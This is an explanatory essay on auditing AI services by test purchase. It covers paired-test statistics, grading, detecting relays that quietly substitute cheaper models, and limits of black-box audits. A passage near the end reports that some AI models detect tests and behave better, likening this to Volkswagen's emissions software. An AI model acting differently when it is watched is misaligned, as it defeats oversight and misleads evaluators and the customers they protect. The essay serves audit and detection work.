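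Random price groups could mislead anyone running a small paired test. At the Seattle Safeway, 8%, 8%, 22% and 62% of shoppers saw four different prices for a box of crackers, so two shoppers picked at random would see different prices about 55% of the time. A tester who sent one black and one white shopper could easily have found a gap and wrongly attributed it to race. If each account stays in its price group, repeating the request from the same two accounts would reproduce the mistake.

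The groups' best-known figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four, applies the average 7% variation in basket totals to a year of groceries. That roughly compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest, and few families would consistently get the most expensive basket if the assignment was random.

The test still had large consequences. On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after publication, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It had offered them to retailers since 2023, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In January 2026, New York's attorney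 general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing.

In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document how they set prices. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The orders may reveal whether personal data affects the prices, which the volunteers could not determine.

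In a paired test, the tester should send both requests within minutes of each other, since a provider can change its model or prices at any time. A coin toss should decide which persona goes first. If persona A always goes first, a service that becomes slower or less generous under load will appear to favour A. Each request should start a new conversation with the memory feature off, unless the test is about memory.

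Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the tester should send each prompt more than once, but repeats are no substitute for new prompts. The API part of *Fake Friend* sent 60 prompts 20 times each, and 53% of the 1,200 answers were harmful. Most of the variation was between prompts. Twenty-four prompts never produced a harmful answer, while the other 36 produced one in 638 of 720 attempts, or 89%. If the 1,200 answers were independent, the 53% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, but with the 60 prompts as the sample the margin is at least 11. Sending 240 different prompts five times each would have cost about the same and provided considerably more information.

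### Recording and grading

For every exchange, the tester should save the full text, including refusals and warnings, with the date, time, location, account settings and any model name on the screen. A screen recording is better than copied text because it also shows temporary notices. Covalen's contractors copied replies into spreadsheets, which makes the replies easy to count. But if a row contains only a prompt and a reply, no one can tell later which version of the chatbot produced the reply.

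Volunteers need especially clear instructions for keeping records. The researchers could use the Instacart prices from only 193 of the 437 people who submitted them. Some had left items out of their screenshots, and others had picked the wrong size of cereal box or the wrong store. A short trial run would probably have revealed many of these mistakes.

Former contractors on the Meta project feared that they might be generating or preserving child abuse material, although two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought they did not qualify as such. A tester who uses child personas should get legal advice beforehand on what to do if such material appears, and on whether keeping it as evidence would be a crime.

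Testers can simply record a price, but graders have to judge whether an answer is harmful or one offer is better than another. The graders should not know which persona received the answer, because a reply about dieting looks worse to someone who knows that the user is 13. Someone else can remove names and ages from the transcripts and shuffle the transcripts before grading. This works less well when the reply itself mentions the user's age, and the tester should report how often that happened.

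Two people should grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. For *Fake Friend*, a second researcher checked the first one's labels and a third helped resolve disputes. This is better than relying on one grader, but a checker who can see the first label is likely to accept it in doubtful cases.

### A paired test worked through

In an invented example, a provider offers some customers a half-price plan when they say they are thinking of cancelling. The tester suspects that younger customers get the offer more often. Persona A is 30 and persona B is 70, and their messages are otherwise identical. The tester records whether the half-price plan appears within the first three replies. The tester runs 200 pairs, with new accounts for each pair.

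| Who gets the offer (invented data) | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both personas | 100 |
| Only persona A | 30 |
| Only persona B | 12 |
| Neither persona | 58 |

Persona A gets the offer 130 times and persona B 112 times. The net gap is (30 − 12)/200, or 9 percentage points. Its standard error is √(30 + 12 − 18²/200)/200, which is about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 15 points.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can use McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the 42 pairs in which the personas got different results. If age made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, so one would expect A to come out ahead in 21 of them. Here A came out ahead in 30 and B in 12. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between these two counts divided by their sum, 18²/42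 = 7.7. This gives a p-value of about 0.006, which means that a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand if age did not matter. An exact calculation, which treats each pair as the toss of a fair coin, gives 0.008.

The other 158 pairs are ties, in which both personas got the offer or neither did. The statistic excludes them because they do not show which persona the service favours, but they do affect the size of the gap. If the same 42 pairs had occurred among 2,000 instead of 200, the p-value would still be 0.006, but the gap would be only 0.9 points, which might be too small for a regulator to pursue.

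A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 130 out of 200 with 112 out of 200 would get a p-value of about 0.07 and might well drop the case. That comparison treats the personas' results as unrelated, although in this example they usually agreed. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by conditions that affect both personas alike, such as a busy hour or a change in the provider's sales policy.

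The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is why each pair needs new accounts.

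## Judging whether the result can be trusted

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but the result can still be misleading for other reasons. Tests for model substitution are a good case to study because the seller names the model, such as Claude Opus, and the customer's answers either come from that model or don't.

Suspicion usually falls on relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Because the customer sees only the text of the reply, a relay can charge for an expensive model, forward the request to a cheap one, and keep the difference.

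### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

In *KBF* (knowledge-boundary fingerprinting), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test relays with obscure factual questions. Questions about common facts can't tell models apart because most models agree on the answers. If a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. They therefore use questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently and other models often answer differently. One example is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 puts at 126°C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that a model reliably repeats also helps identify it.

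The tester first asks the official version of the model, called the reference, to propose such facts, and keeps the questions that the reference answers consistently. The tester then asks those questions again and counts how many answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3 of 224 did. Three is too few for a precise estimate, so the tester allows for a true rate as high as about 4.4%, the upper 99% confidence bound.

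Finally, the tester sends the same questions to the relay. By a rough calculation, the method flags a relay selling Sonnet only if it has at least 16 mismatches out of 224, or 7%. One relay had about 12 and passed, while another had about 30.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on every pairing of 16 models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price class. It flagged none of the 16 controls, in which the tester compared a model with itself. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67. Preparing the questions costs extra, about $7 for six leading models in May 2026, but testers can reuse them.

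A relay may also send only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, for the easiest of eight model pairings to detect, the method caught 95% of relays that diverted 15% of requests. With GLM-5 standing in for Claude Sonnet, detection reached 95% only when the relay diverted 55% of requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found an even wider range of detection rates with a different method, which uses a downloaded copy of the advertised model to measure how unusual each purchased answer would be for that model. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the substitute and the settings. A detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also names the substitute.

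KBF is also limited because its reference comes from the official API. If the developer itself quietly switched to a cheaper model, the reference would change too, and a same-day comparison would not reveal the switch.

### What a flag proves

Zero false alarms in 16 controls is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 17%, 16 honest endpoints would all pass about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out a rate of up to about 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. For larger numbers of trials, three divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit as the exact calculation.

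| Independent trials, none with an error | Highest error rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fang and colleagues later ran 28 more controls without a false alarm. Counting all 44 controls would lower the limit to 6.6%. However, 15 of the later controls used models from the first set, so the 28 add somewhat less evidence than 28 new models would.

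In the field, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms. With a false-positive rate of 17%, 28 honest endpoints would produce nearly five flags on average, so seven would not be surprising. With a rate of 6.6%, they would produce about two. The individual results are more informative than the total. Two of the seven flagged endpoints were close to the threshold, with mismatches on 8–9% of questions. On another platform, the researchers measured the supposed Claude Opus and the supposed Sonnet in three separate rounds and found mismatches on 47.9% and 43.8% of questions, which chance does not plausibly explain.

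A tester should repeat borderline tests and have the option of reporting no verdict. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, builds this into a method for identifying unnamed models, with "cannot attribute" as a possible result. Models split text into small chunks called tokens, and the method compares how many tokens the same prompt produces in different models. Short prompts alone produced three false matches, which disappeared when Xi added longer texts.

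The false-positive rate matters even more for a widely quoted figure from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 (45.83%) failed an identity check using LLMmap. When Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest controls. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures. The rate may not carry over, because Zhang and colleagues trained their own set of fingerprints, and Fang and colleagues were testing LLMmap as a rival to their own method. There was also other evidence of a problem, as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

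When a test flags a service, even correctly, it shows only that the service's answers differ from the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify models by which numbers, letters or colours they tend to pick when asked to choose one. Changing the settings sometimes triggered a flag even though the model was the same. They note that outputs alone can't show whether a service has substituted another model, added a search tool or changed something else.

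The cause may also be accidental. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained again in spring 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three product changes affected different groups of users at different times, while the model stayed the same. These explanations come from Anthropic, but a tester who bought access in those weeks could not have ruled them out.

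Some patterns make an accident less likely. Seven relay platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. Fang and colleagues flagged the cheap version on five of them and the expensive version on one. That is what one would expect if relays were saving money on the cheap version, though it might just run with different settings. Purchase records would be better evidence of intent, for example if they showed that a relay had sold a million Opus requests but bought hardly any. Only the relay, its suppliers or an authority with the power to demand documents can produce those records. Without them, a tester should report that the answers were inconsistent with the advertised model, and should not call it fraud.

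### Rare failures and shared accounts

The arithmetic for false alarms also applies to safety failures. If a chatbot gives no harmful answer in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. In a service that handles a million such conversations a month, that would mean 10,000 failures a month. Readers should be suspicious of a report of "no failures" that omits the number of trials. Testers can work out beforehand how many trials they need by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

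Those trials also have to be independent, and 300 prompts from one account usually are not. During one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, a customer whose request went to the wrong type of server was likely to have later requests sent there too. A tester using one account could therefore have missed the bug entirely or encountered it repeatedly.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per account and ρ measures how alike the results from one account are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a tester sends 30 prompts from each of ten accounts and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 6.8, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to only about 44 independent ones. If the tester sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as nearly 7%, instead of 1%.

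If failures cluster in a few accounts, the trials are probably not independent. Dependence can't be detected this way when there are no failures, so it is safer to use many accounts with a few prompts each. Similarly, in their simulations of partial substitution, Fang and colleagues counted each request of up to ten questions as one observation because the same model would answer all of them.

### Updates and untypical customers

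A correct finding can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Fang and colleagues repeated their questions after seven weeks, and all 16 models still matched their stored answers. Nearly six months after the start, they retested 11 of the models, and ten still matched. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A tester who relied on the old answers would probably have flagged an honest relay selling GLM-5.

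The clearest sign of this problem is a reference that no longer matches its own earlier answers. Testers should check the reference on the same day as the relay. For a chatbot without a reference, they can run a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test, and again shortly before publication. The report should give the dates of these checks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the 2025 bugs, lists fixes on 12 September and the incident's closure five days later. A test from August would still have been accurate for that month, but might not have described the service after the fixes.

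Asking the company for comment before the last round of tests may prompt it to change the service, so Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their study. They also point out that an endpoint that passes once may later switch models, so passing and failing results both need dates.

The mix of personas in a test can distort the overall failure rate, even if the service stays the same. Suppose a chatbot fails 20% of teenagers and 2% of adults. A test with equal numbers of each will find a failure rate of 11%, but if only 5% of real users are teenagers, their overall rate is 2.9%. Large differences between personas are a sign that the overall figure depends on the mix. The remedy is to report each group separately and combine the results only if the real proportions are known.

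The conversations may be unrealistic too. Few teenagers ask 20 prepared questions about self-harm in a row, and a service may respond differently to someone who mentions it once between questions about homework. Testers can check for this by asking volunteers to talk to the service in their own words and comparing the results with those from the prepared questions.

### When the seller recognises the tester

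Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. The company admitted using the software in September 2015.

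An AI company could likewise treat known testers better than other customers, and some AI models detect tests and behave differently, even if nobody intended this. Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, but the service recognises 60% of the tests and answers all of those well. Failures can then occur only in the other 40%, so the measured failure rate is 4%. A result with no failures is also weaker evidence. If the service recognised 60% of 300 failure-free trials, only 120 show how it treats ordinary customers, and the failure rate for them could be as high as 2.5%.

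Testers could correct for recognised tests if they knew what share of tests the company recognised, but in practice nobody outside the company knows this. Warning signs include better results on accounts the company can link to a tester, or a sudden improvement on published prompts but not on new ones. The remedy is to test under ordinary conditions and compare the results with those of the official test, which is the comparison that exposed Volkswagen. New accounts and unpublished prompts help by making tests harder to recognise. Fang and colleagues also rewrote their questions in four other formats, some close to ordinary requests, and still detected every substitution they tried.

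If a service recognises some of the tests, the resulting error nearly always favours the seller. A good score may then be much weaker evidence than it seems, although any harmful answers the tests found still count.

### What a purchase cannot reveal

Some facts never reach the customer, including details of what they are billed for. Many models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 used about 25 hidden tokens for each token of the answer. At the paper's listed price of $40 per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost about 53 cents, with only 2 cents of that paying for text the customer can read.

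A provider could overstate the number of hidden tokens or pad them with useless text. Sun and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not show that any provider does it. They also tried to predict the length of the hidden text, to see whether a customer could spot an implausible bill. Their predictions came within 25% of the true number less than a third of the time, so a provider that added 10% to every bill would be very hard to catch from outside. Auditors could check bills against coded summaries of the hidden text, but this requires the provider to publish them and would not expose padding that the model actually produced.

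Test purchases are also a poor way to find causes. They may show that a hiring tool ranks women lower, but not whether the training data, the instructions or a later filter is responsible. They also show nothing about conditions nobody tried, such as another language or the third month of a subscription. The testers of ChatGPT's parental alerts would have reached a different conclusion if they had used only accounts with weeks of alarming conversations.

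*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits need more than a model's outputs. There are so many possible prompts that testers can find failures but can hardly rule them out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. If it gives conservatives and liberals similar answers in a few hundred conversations, that is some evidence that it doesn't. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence, but this requires access to the model itself. With that access, auditors can also retrain a copy to look for dangerous abilities that normally stay hidden. Training data and development records can help them trace a fault to its source.

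Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reply to part of this. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who has only the data or procedure can't know how the finished model behaves. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the finished model, though they accept that its answers can't reveal the developers' intentions. This is a good argument against inspecting only data or code, but it has less force against Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have the finished model as well.

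A stronger argument for test purchases is that ordinary customers may receive something other than the model an auditor examines inside the company, and only a purchase shows what they receive. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of querying a system this way are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. Volkswagen's laboratory emissions results came from real cars, yet they did not match those cars' emissions on the road.

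The two kinds of access work best together. *API-TAIL* already combines them for models that anyone can download, using the model's internal probabilities to judge answers bought from a seller. An authority with access to a closed model could do the same with answers its staff had bought under cover identities. It could then check whether customers were getting the model it had inspected, though it might still miss the substitution if a closely related model answered one request in ten.
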